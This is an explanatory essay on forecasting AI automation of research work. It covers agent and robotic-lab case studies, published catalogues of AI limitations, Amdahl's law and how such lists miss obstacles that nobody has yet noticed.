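# Reasoning about unknown bottlenecks in forecasts of AI automating research work

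## What is an unknown bottleneck in automated research?

Research automation means AI systems doing scientific or technical research that people now do, from single tasks to whole projects. AI companies want to automate AI research first. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Forecasters who try to predict when research will be automated often start by listing what these agents still cannot do, then estimate how long each gap will take to close.

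A bottleneck is a missing ability or a scarce input that limits the pace of the whole research process. It is binding if it limits progress now. An unknown bottleneck is one that a forecaster has not listed, because nobody has noticed it or because it does not yet slow anything down. Whether a bottleneck is unknown depends on the list, so one forecaster's unknown bottleneck can be another's main worry. If unknown bottlenecks are common and slow to clear, the dates that forecasters derive from their lists will tend to be too early.

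### An AI project

Research on AI involves studying earlier work, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results and writing them up. An agent could get stuck at any of these steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated where this happens in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central question to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and the open web.

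For one of the questions, the agent had to design a detector for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to flag when incoming data no longer resembled the data the model was built for. People had chosen this question, so nobody tested whether the agent could choose one. The agent surveyed the literature without trouble and proposed hypotheses that resembled the human authors' early ideas. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, it found the fault and fixed it.

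The agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests on artificially altered data. It had 110 hours left but did not return to any of them. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Ten rounds of AI review each returned a "weak reject", and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, scored the result 1 out of 6 and called its central inference "a huge leap".

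So judgement, rather than engineering, held the project up. Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew an AI had written the work, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the verdicts were not close, and a rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software failed in much the same way. The experiment is better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of how soon they will improve.

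### A laboratory project

Laboratory science also has to wait for physical processes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) instead of in living cells. Here too, people chose the direction and the objective, as Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told R&D World.

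GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, and software rejected any design the robots could not execute. The robots mixed and measured the reactions, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds in six months, the test protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier method.

GPT-5's own errors did little to hold back the work, since only two of the 480 plates in those rounds had fundamental design flaws, but there were other obstacles. In the first round, repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, and Ginkgo's staff had to dilute some stock solutions and change others that were forming solids before the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have lowered the cost, but most of them were not for sale. Reactions normally incubated for 20 hours, but this stretched to as long as 30 when the laboratory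 was busy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists among the project's limitations that people had to work on protocols and reagents and that the result covers a single protein.

Hur and Lee (2026) argue in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* that the physical experiment, and no longer the agent, sets the schedule in this kind of science. That seems broadly right, but the physical experiment includes more than incubation. Six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days if all the plates in each round had incubated side by side, yet the project took six months. Preparing materials, ordering reagents, fixing the measurements and queueing for machines probably took far more time than the incubations did. A forecaster who listed only the 20-hour incubations would have identified a real delay but missed most of the waiting.

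### Three ways a list can fail

Sometimes nobody has noticed the obstacle. For example, an ingredient that formed solids in its stock bottle was an obstacle to GPT-5 getting usable data, and people don't list problems like that when they forecast AI progress.

Some obstacles limit research only after others have been removed. Commercial kits for cell-free synthesis are priced for human-paced work, but a robotic laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. OpenAI points out that the cost of reagents becomes the limit at that scale. An earlier research group had already cut the cost of most reagents, so lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the remaining cost. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a possible case on a much larger scale. Dividing research among many workers and combining their results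 requires its own tools and methods. A shortage of these tools is hard to notice while researchers are scarce, but if AI makes research labour plentiful, coordination could become the bottleneck.

Sometimes the forecaster lists an obstacle but misjudges its difficulty. Before the AI project began, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of engineering errors that they could not resolve. This was too pessimistic, as the agents resolved every such problem except one bug in the agent software, which Kirgis and colleagues patched by hand. The collaborators were better at predicting the agents' judgement, with ten of twelve correctly expecting them to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

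An unknown bottleneck is an obstacle that nobody has noticed or that does not yet limit progress. It differs from a misjudged obstacle, which already has an estimate that may be too high or too low and that tests can correct. Without an estimate, a forecaster can only add some allowance for the unknown bottleneck, and the size of that allowance is hard to argue about. Toner and colleagues found that when no major bottleneck has appeared, it is difficult to tell whether none exists or whether it has "not yet begun to bite", so participants in their workshop could interpret the same period of progress either way.

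### Missing abilities and scarce inputs

A bottleneck can be a missing ability or a limited input. Knowing when to abandon an approach is an ability, and if the next model has it, every copy of that model will have it too. Computing power, data and laboratory time are inputs, and even a more capable model has to wait for an incubation to finish. Among the candidate bottlenecks that Toner and colleagues discuss, tasks that resist automation are a matter of ability, while computing power and "last-mile" data (the records of real work that a system may need to learn a particular job) are inputs.

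The distinction is easy to get wrong in practice. In the two main runs of the AI project, the agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, so a larger budget would have helped little. Bad planning explains much of the apparent shortage of money in the rerun, where GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone.

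Greater ability can also reduce how much of an input research needs. Hur and Lee propose an agent that predicts an expensive measurement from a cheap one, such as a metal's tensile strength from a quick hardness test, and orders the expensive measurement only when the prediction is uncertain. Their laboratory is still under construction, and the plan has no results yet. The approach is also limited because a hardness test cannot detect the hidden pores that make some parts fail under tension.

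### Amdahl's law

How much can one slow step matter? Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a first answer. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI accelerates a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest as it was. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does its share of a project 100 times faster, and that share is 90% of the work, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its old time, a speed-up of about 9.2. If the share is 50%, the project takes 0.505 of its old time, a speed-up of about 1.98. Even infinitely fast AI would raise these speed-ups only to 10 and 2.

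A forecaster might think that a goal is ten years away at the old pace of research and that AI will speed up 90% of the work a hundredfold. The forecast would then be about 13 months. If the forecaster has overlooked slow steps that reduce the accelerated share to 50%, the true figure is about five years, even though the AI is the same.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies this argument to laboratory research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of that time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, extends the argument to slow steps outside the laboratory, such as building telescopes and certifying aircraft as safe.

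The law assumes that researchers do the same tasks in the same proportions before and after the acceleration, but they can shift towards the tasks that have sped up and do less of those that are still slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, comes with a note that companies rich in AI labour may shift towards research that needs less computing power for experiments. The formula understates the speed-up to the extent that companies can make this shift.

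The mix of research tasks can also change for the worse. In Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" model, AI takes over some tasks, but further progress turns out to require new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Earlier surveys of how researchers spend their time would have missed this work because nobody was doing it. Progress could still be very fast in this model, and people would remain central to it. Amdahl's law is useful for taking existing slow steps into account, but it is a weak guide to what research will consist of once AI does most of today's tasks.

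### Which milestone?

An obstacle can delay one forecast and be irrelevant to another. Forecasts of automated AI research mostly use these milestones:

- **Superhuman coder.** Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, on 5% of its computing budget. Coding includes implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding its priority.
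- **Automated coder.** This is a lower bar on speed and cost: the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the exact version from the AI Futures Project, the AI working alone would be as productive in a present-day company as the human coders working without any AI. It too may use 5% of the company's computing power.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The system must qualify as an automated coder and also have the "research taste" of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's top researcher. Research taste is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

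The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are mostly failures of research taste. They could persist for years without delaying an automated coder, but while they did, they would rule out a superhuman AI researcher. The online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* contains a useful rule for such cases, which is to read each milestone as a claim about the required ability at which AI is weakest. A superhuman coder has to beat human engineers at every engineering task, including the one that is hardest for AI.

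A bottleneck can also be a scarce input, such as computing power for experiments or laboratory time. A shortage of computing power need not stop a system from qualifying as an automated coder, but it can slow the research that leads from there to a superhuman AI researcher. A shortage of laboratory time hardly affects any of these milestones, but it may matter most for a forecast of automated biology.

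### How to read a forecast date

Forecasters usually give a spread of dates. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published theirs for the automated coder. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. January 2030 is the median, the date that the event is as likely to precede as to follow. June 2027 to October 2070 is the 80% interval, the range with an 80% chance of containing the true date. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it stretches much further on the late side: its early end lies about two and a half years before the median and its late end about forty years after. (The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. After an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the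 superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as the likely case, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.)

Forecasters often model the time needed to clear an obstacle with a lognormal distribution, which is right-skewed in months but symmetrical in ratios. Lifland gave an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months for making a capable AI coder fast and cheap enough to count as superhuman. The distribution is symmetrical in ratios, so its median is the square root of 1 × 48, or about 6.9 months, far below the interval's midpoint of 24.5 months.

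Unlisted obstacles add time, sometimes a lot, so they tend to lengthen the late side of a forecast. Whether they also move the median depends on how many possible futures they occur in. For example, an obstacle that delays only the futures in which the automated coder already arrives after January 2030 would not change Lifland's August median.

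## What do the catalogues of AI's limitations contain, and how have they held up?

A catalogue of limitations is a published list of what current AI systems cannot do. Researchers compile these catalogues from interviews, tests or earlier papers, and forecasters can use them as ready-made lists of obstacles. The oldest one below dates from 2020, so enough time has passed to check whether its entries were right.

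### Missing abilities

Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* listed 34 limitations of deep learning, and the list later grew to 40. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, and nearly all current AI depends on it. The limitations came from interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, just before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The experts included psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians as well as AI researchers. They answered questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do and which of its limitations other people seemed not to notice.

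The benchmark was an AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills that paid work requires. Some entries are elementary, such as constructing grammatical sentences or understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight, while others are very broad, such as common sense. The list also includes conscious perception, which nobody knows how to test for. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording, so several entries may describe the same problem under different names.

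Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted early warnings of rapid progress, which they called canaries. They drew a map with an arrow from each ability to the abilities it might help unlock, then looked for those with the most outgoing arrows. The two they identified were the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations and flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. They drew this map themselves, without the experts, and described it as preliminary.

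A narrower list concerns AI research alone. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) held hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models. Four interviewees named reliability as an obstacle, four named open-ended planning, and three named reasoning over long inputs such as a whole code repository. Two named deep reasoning, such as working out how a design decision in one part of a system will affect the others, and two named novelty. About half of those who raised reliability, planning or long inputs expected the problem to shrink substantially within five years, but nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty expected this.

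In October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its list, which concerns AI that could automate most cognitive labour, including most research. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight indicators of progress from a literature review, expert interviews and a workshop for the institute's researchers. The institute's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), discusses six weaknesses: tasks whose results are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

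AISI attached evidence to the entries in this list and suggested what progress would look like. For complex environments, it cited an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. For hard-to-verify work, it suggested that an AI winning an essay prize judged by people would be a sign of progress. This makes the list easier to grade than the one from 2020, where an entry like "concept formation" could remain unresolved indefinitely.

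### Scarce inputs

Interviewers who ask what AI cannot do will mostly hear about the abilities it lacks. The research organisation Forethought instead asked what would still slow an AI company down if AI's abilities were not the limit. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, each copy having that employee's skills and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

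The researchers thought the bottlenecks would mainly be computing power for experiments and the time that experiments take to run. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Another stressed that robotics and the control of fusion reactors need real-world data, which would arrive very slowly compared with the thinking. Small experiments, which need less computing power, would help only up to a point, because some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

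The five researchers guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. If the accelerated work goes 900 times as fast, Amdahl's formula roughly implies that AI would accelerate about 50% of the work for a twofold overall speed-up and about 95% for a twentyfold one. So people who agreed on the main bottleneck were very far apart on how much it matters.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) allowed for limits in both AI's abilities and its inputs. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former employees of the leading AI companies. Potential constraints came up in 16 interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 of these and data in five. One participant described a "bootstrapping level" that models must reach before they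 can improve themselves. This would include being able to evaluate their own answers, after which human time would no longer be a constraint.

Fifteen participants also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought producing ideas was easy enough but telling good ones from bad was hard. One PhD student said most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to spot the valuable ideas.

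Field and colleagues then used an AI model to sort the participants, from transcripts, by how they saw the route to automated AI research. The categories ran from "clear path" through "major obstacles" to "unknown unknowns", and nobody was placed in the last. This is weak evidence that the participants thought there were no unknown obstacles, both because a model did the sorting and because the interviewers had asked where the constraints lay, a question people tend to answer with constraints they can name. Still, the result illustrates why an ordinary interview produces a list of obstacles and very little about what the list leaves out.

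### Agents in the laboratory and under test

For agents in the natural sciences, the nearest equivalent is a position paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). It groups the challenges into four themes. One is the "McNamara fallacy" in choosing problems, or attending to what is easy to measure and neglecting the rest. Another is the lack of tacit knowledge and records of failure in the text that models learn from. Experimenters never write down much of what they learn at the bench, and journals publish few failed experiments. The paper also argues that training models towards answers that people prefer narrows the range of ideas the models produce, and that current scientific benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to.

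The paper mainly argues that greater scale and better tools will not remove these problems, because they come from how developers train and deploy the models. It also holds that AI scientists are possible if developers change those methods. Because it argues for a definite position, the paper is a good source of possible obstacles but a poor guide to how common each one is.

Researchers who watch agents fail list more mundane limitations. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover scientific findings, has a table of failures at each stage of research. Some agents drifted from the question, ran an experiment on only a handful of samples, or wrote the script for an experiment but never ran it. Others kept launching unnecessary experiments and never finished, or ran the right experiment but overlooked the trend in the results. The table also lists missing access permissions.

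*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports six recurring failure modes from four attempts at autonomous research. In one attempt, AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, coding and writing, but a smaller share of the work on the hypothesis, because a person had set the area in which to search. This matches the division between ideas and execution that interviewees described to Field and colleagues. The small failures in *FIRE-Bench*, such as an agent not running its code, have no counterpart in those interviews, and few experts would think to mention them if asked what stands between today's AI and automated science.

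### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the five lists that rest on interviews. Matching the entries takes some judgement, since each list has its own vocabulary.

| Obstacle | Cremer and Whittlestone | Owen | Forethought | AISI | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ideas | Theorising and hypothesising | Novelty | – | Original insight | Ideation |
| Long or open-ended tasks | Hierarchical decomposition | Open-ended planning | – | Long tasks | – |
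| Work without a clear score | Metric identification | – | – | Hard-to-verify tasks | Validating ideas |
| Learning on the job | Continual learning, flexible memory | Long-context reasoning | – | Adaptability | – |
| Messy surroundings | Brittle environments | – | – | Complex environments | – |
| Reliability | Uncertainty estimation | Reliability | – | Reliability | – |
| Computing power | Scalability | Cost of running agents | Experiments | – | Computing power |
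| Data | Inaccessible data | Undocumented work | Real-world data | – | Quality and quantity |
| On this list only | Grammar, object permanence and others | Researchers' need to know their own code | Communication inside companies | None | Threshold for self-improvement |

Every list except Forethought's includes a lack of original ideas, which Forethought's scenario assumed the AI copies already had. Only Owen's list includes a concern from two researchers who doubted that they could hand over all their coding, because they learn about a problem by implementing it and might understand their results less well if an agent did that for them.

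All six of AISI's headings have a counterpart on an earlier list. But the lists are not independent, because AISI drew partly on a literature review and had funded Owen's interviews, and Field and colleagues knew the earlier interview studies. The agreement between the lists is therefore weaker evidence that they are nearly complete than it would be if five groups had worked without knowledge of each other.

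### How selection shapes a list

An interview-based list usually includes an obstacle because one of the interviewees has run into it. In Owen's sample, researchers who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. For two others, running experiments was a significant part of the work, and one of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. Another interviewee said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not describe. Interviews with eight different people might have produced a list that included none of these obstacles.

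AISI's list also reflects its interviewees' expectations about AI. Most of them think that scaling language models further will be enough to automate most cognitive labour. AISI chose them to study obstacles in the relatively near future, and it warns that the result does not represent the full range of expert opinion. People who believe that current AI lacks something fundamental would probably have given other answers. AISI also cautions that its list may be incomplete because "new, unforeseen bottlenecks may emerge".

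Forethought found its five researchers through professional contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI improving its own successors), and ten through personal networks and recommendations. These researchers are unusually interested in the question, which helps in collecting arguments but makes the counts hard to interpret. If 11 of 25 such people mention computing power, the share among AI researchers in general could be quite different.

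In this sample, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. One former company researcher explained the disagreement by saying that people inside the labs remember the arguments of two and four years ago that "just turned out to be false". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who does not criticise seems not to know enough. More sceptical participants said that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

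These explanations could all be true, and none of them shows who is right about the obstacles. They suggest, though, that the number of interviews is a poor measure of how thorough a list is. Field and colleagues found that people with similar affiliations tended to think alike, so the tenth researcher from the same few companies will probably add less than the first from somewhere else. Cremer and Whittlestone had the most varied sample and the longest list, although the list is long partly because they kept near-duplicates.

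### Grading the entries in December 2026

The most basic entries from 2020 are the easiest to grade. Language models can now write grammatical sentences, follow the plot of long texts and answer open-ended questions about images. Cremer and Whittlestone defined mathematical reasoning as the ability to develop and search for proofs and to follow logical deductions, and AI can now do this at the level of research mathematics. At least four of the 34 limitations are therefore gone. A more generous grader might say half are gone, but there is no agreed test for entries such as common sense and analogical reasoning.

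AI has partly overcome its limitations on **long tasks**. In October 2025 AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours, but that this could change soon. It relied on the research organisation METR, which had found that AI's time horizon on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If the doubling continued, AI would have a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2030.

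By December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some finish far larger jobs. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed had suggested, as a milestone, an AI that could write 10,000 correct lines of code and rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Translation is a favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' AI project kept working without help, but they used the time badly. This limitation has therefore been largely overcome for well-specified software, but only partly for open-ended research.

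**Reliability** has improved but remains an obstacle. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out in 2024 that if an agent tries a new design and reports that it failed, a researcher cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Two years later, agents make fewer coding mistakes that they cannot repair, but the same doubt applies to their conclusions. Someone who read only the final paper from the AI project, and not the weak tests behind it, might have believed that the abandoned ideas did not work.

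**Hard-to-verify work** was the entry where the evidence changed most during 2026. The AI project published in July had exposed poor research judgement, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported a much better result on one part of that judgement. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

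Forethought's interviewees had hoped for this kind of gain, in which better choices get more out of limited computing power. But efficiency can be measured only when a task's result can be scored, and the experts did not give the model the harder job of deciding what a good result would be. Neither study tests work outside AI research, such as a long-term business decision, the sort of example AISI had in mind. The limitation seems partly overcome, with rapid progress.

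**Adaptability** is the most persistent limitation in the catalogues. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release, was on the 2020 list, and some of AISI's interviewees thought in 2025 that AI could not automate most cognitive labour without it. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (August 2026), a literature survey, still lists memory and adaptation as unresolved. This would be weak evidence alone, because surveys draw on papers that tested older models. But Kirgis and colleagues observed a related problem directly. Agents have to condense the record of their earlier work when it grows too long, and in doing so they lost the use of instructions they had received, which researchers call "context rot".

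Flexible memory was one of Cremer and Whittlestone's two canaries, abilities whose arrival would warn of advances in many others. Those advances came without it, including in mathematical reasoning and long tasks, while memory stayed on the lists of limitations. A forecaster who waited for this canary would have missed the advances of the last six years. Developers may find a way around most of an obstacle even when it is real and persistent.

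### Mathematics as a test of original insight

Most of AISI's interviewees agreed in 2025 that AI's failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. AISI observed that agents for writing scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

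The results that followed solved some of the best-known problems in the field. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. In the same month, an AI-generated proof established how fast two large n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the number of steps grows as n to the power 2.25. Researchers had spent decades bringing the best known exponent down to about 2.37. Many of them expected the true answer to be 2, so it is hard to describe this result as recycling existing ideas.

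Still, these successes test only part of what the catalogues mean by original insight, because people had already posed the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or advanced roughly one in eleven. That rate is very good in mathematics, where little is lost when an attempt fails and software can check a finished proof line by line. It would be far too low in a field where every attempt takes a month of laboratory time.

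In 2025, AISI had classed mathematics as a field with easily verified results, where AI already matched human experts in some areas. It proposed other signs of original insight: more AI-generated hypotheses that hold up when tested, and AI-written papers in top journals. Proofs of known conjectures are also little evidence of whether AI can find questions worth asking. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but regarded solutions as a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

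Forecasters should split the "original insight" entry in two. The obstacle can fairly be graded as overcome for solving problems that people have stated precisely, but open for choosing which problems to solve. In autumn 2026, a single grade for both would have been misleading.

### Obstacles that fell early

Several of the listed obstacles were overcome sooner than the people who listed them expected. In 2024, the two most optimistic of Owen's eight interviewees predicted that agents would implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. The other six expected less progress by 2029. Judging by the engineering in the AI project, agents could do this after about two years.

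The interviewees who named novelty and deep reasoning as obstacles seem to have underestimated the pace of progress on both. They did not predict substantial improvement within five years, but the mathematical results arrived after little more than two. Only two people named each obstacle, and they had low confidence in their predictions, so the error is weak evidence about experts in general. All eight interviewees correctly expected coding and debugging to be easier to automate than forming hypotheses and analysing results, which is still true of agents in July 2026.

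AISI's list has held up better than Owen's, partly because it is newer and partly because it avoided firm dates. AISI also said explicitly that long tasks might soon stop being a weakness. But the list's treatment of original insight became outdated quickly, at least for mathematics. The lists were generally accurate about what AI could not do, but much less accurate about how long that would last.

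### Obstacles recognised late

Anyone can check years later whether a listed obstacle is still there, but an obstacle missing from the list can be counted only after somebody has run into it. Any count of missed obstacles is therefore a minimum.

Comparing older lists of limitations with newer ones turns up some candidates for previously unknown bottlenecks. The 34 limitations from 2020 do not include context rot or agents' failure to run experiments they have written. Both became visible only once agents could work on a project for hours or days. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a narrowing of models' ideas, which may come from the training on human preferences that developers use to make models more useful. If so, fixing one weakness created another that no survey of the earlier systems could have found.

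Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the AI project with Kirgis, offer two more examples. One is training environments, which are automatically scored simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it was unclear how much good environments mattered until they proved useful for inference scaling, in which a model gets better results by using more computation on each problem. The other is the energy supply for data centres. They say people did not realise how much this mattered until companies began investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the centres.

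Training environments are a less clear-cut case. Cremer and Whittlestone's list includes learning in simulation, and the experts behind it disagreed about whether sufficiently complex environments would be enough to teach a neural network to plan, so the idea was familiar in 2020. But nothing in the list suggests that good environments would be scarce, or that companies would have to build them in large numbers. The experts had thought of learning in simulation as an ability that AI lacked, and it later turned out to depend on the supply of environments as well.

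Energy is a better example of a gap in the catalogues. No entry in the table concerns it directly. Four of the five lists include computing power in some form, which could cover energy, since data centres need electricity. But a forecaster could allow for the time it takes to make more chips and still overlook the time it takes to build power stations and grid connections, so a broad entry can hide an obstacle as effectively as leaving it out.

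Specialists did foresee the energy problem. In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study, which Forethought cites, that examined electric power as one of the possible limits on scaling AI training until 2030. People who study AI's abilities and people who study its physical inputs had been compiling separate lists, and a forecaster who read both would have known about energy in good time. The example is therefore weaker than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest as evidence for obstacles that nobody can foresee.

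Neither example includes an estimate of the delay it caused. Shortages of training environments and electricity may have held AI back by months, or companies may have dealt with them quickly enough that there was little delay. AI still completed the long tasks and mathematical proofs of 2026 despite both shortages.

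## Can a list of obstacles ever be complete?

A forecaster could close some of the gaps in the catalogues by interviewing more people from more places, but others would remain however many people took part. An agent that fails early never reaches the steps where its other weaknesses would show. Experts cannot put all of their skill into words, and some of the work that will one day slow research down does not exist yet.

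### Early failures hide later ones

Suppose a research project has ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each one. Only about one run in 500 will reach the tenth step, so observers will learn a lot about the early steps but almost nothing about the last. If the chance rises to 90% per step, 39% of runs will reach the tenth. Observers will then be able to see any weakness there, so the list of known limitations may grow even though the agent has improved.

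Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected engineering errors to stop the agents in the AI project. If that had happened, the agents would never have got far enough to abandon promising ideas on thin evidence, and readers would have learned very little about the agents' judgement.

The project may have another hidden weakness of the same kind. AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, which suggests that AI can already recognise bad research. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers judge quality or reject everything. If the reviewers cannot recognise good work, that will become a problem only once agents produce good papers.

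Evaluators can partly solve this problem by testing later steps separately. For example, they could give the AI reviewers a mix of good and bad papers written by people. But this only works for steps someone has thought to test. Some failures also seem to come from the length of the run. Over six days, the agents lost track of explicit rules about how long to explore and how many pages to write. A test that started them on a fresh task with clean notes might have missed this.

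### Skills that researchers cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a face without being able to say how, and much research skill is tacit in the same way. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* gives the example of simplicity. Scientists prefer simple theories, but nobody has a precise measure of simplicity, and the right amount varies from field to field. Specialists judge it from experience that Salmon considers "far too rich" to spell out.

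An interviewee who relies on such a skill can at best give it a broad name, such as "judgement" or "research taste", which gives a forecaster little idea of what an AI would have to learn. Even people who have watched an agent fail may disagree about what it lacked. The collaborators on the AI project had the full logs and still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or had become locked into an early conclusion.

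Assumptions that a whole field shares are even harder to list. Alessandro Volta's battery gave scientists a steady electric current in 1800, but Hans Christian Oersted did not discover that a current moves a compass needle until 1820. The needle turns to lie across the wire, a direction people would not have expected. Salmon thinks that others had apparently not tried the experiment because of their metaphysical commitments. A physicist listing the obstacles to progress in 1810 is unlikely to have included a belief that seemed obviously true.

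AI may still be able to learn a skill that people cannot describe. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, which held that computers can do only what a programmer can write rules for. Deep learning proved this wrong, because models learn from examples without anyone having to state the rules. Tacit skill is therefore a bigger problem for people listing obstacles than for people building AI. It can remain an obstacle where AI has neither recorded examples nor a clear score to learn from, as with much of what experimenters know about lab work.

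### Work that does not exist yet

Any list of research tasks will become incomplete if progress creates new kinds of research work, as in the "expanding pie" model. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It calls the list a "best first attempt" and asks readers to point out anything it missed. Readers can only suggest tasks that researchers already do, so their additions won't cover new kinds of work that researchers have by 2030.

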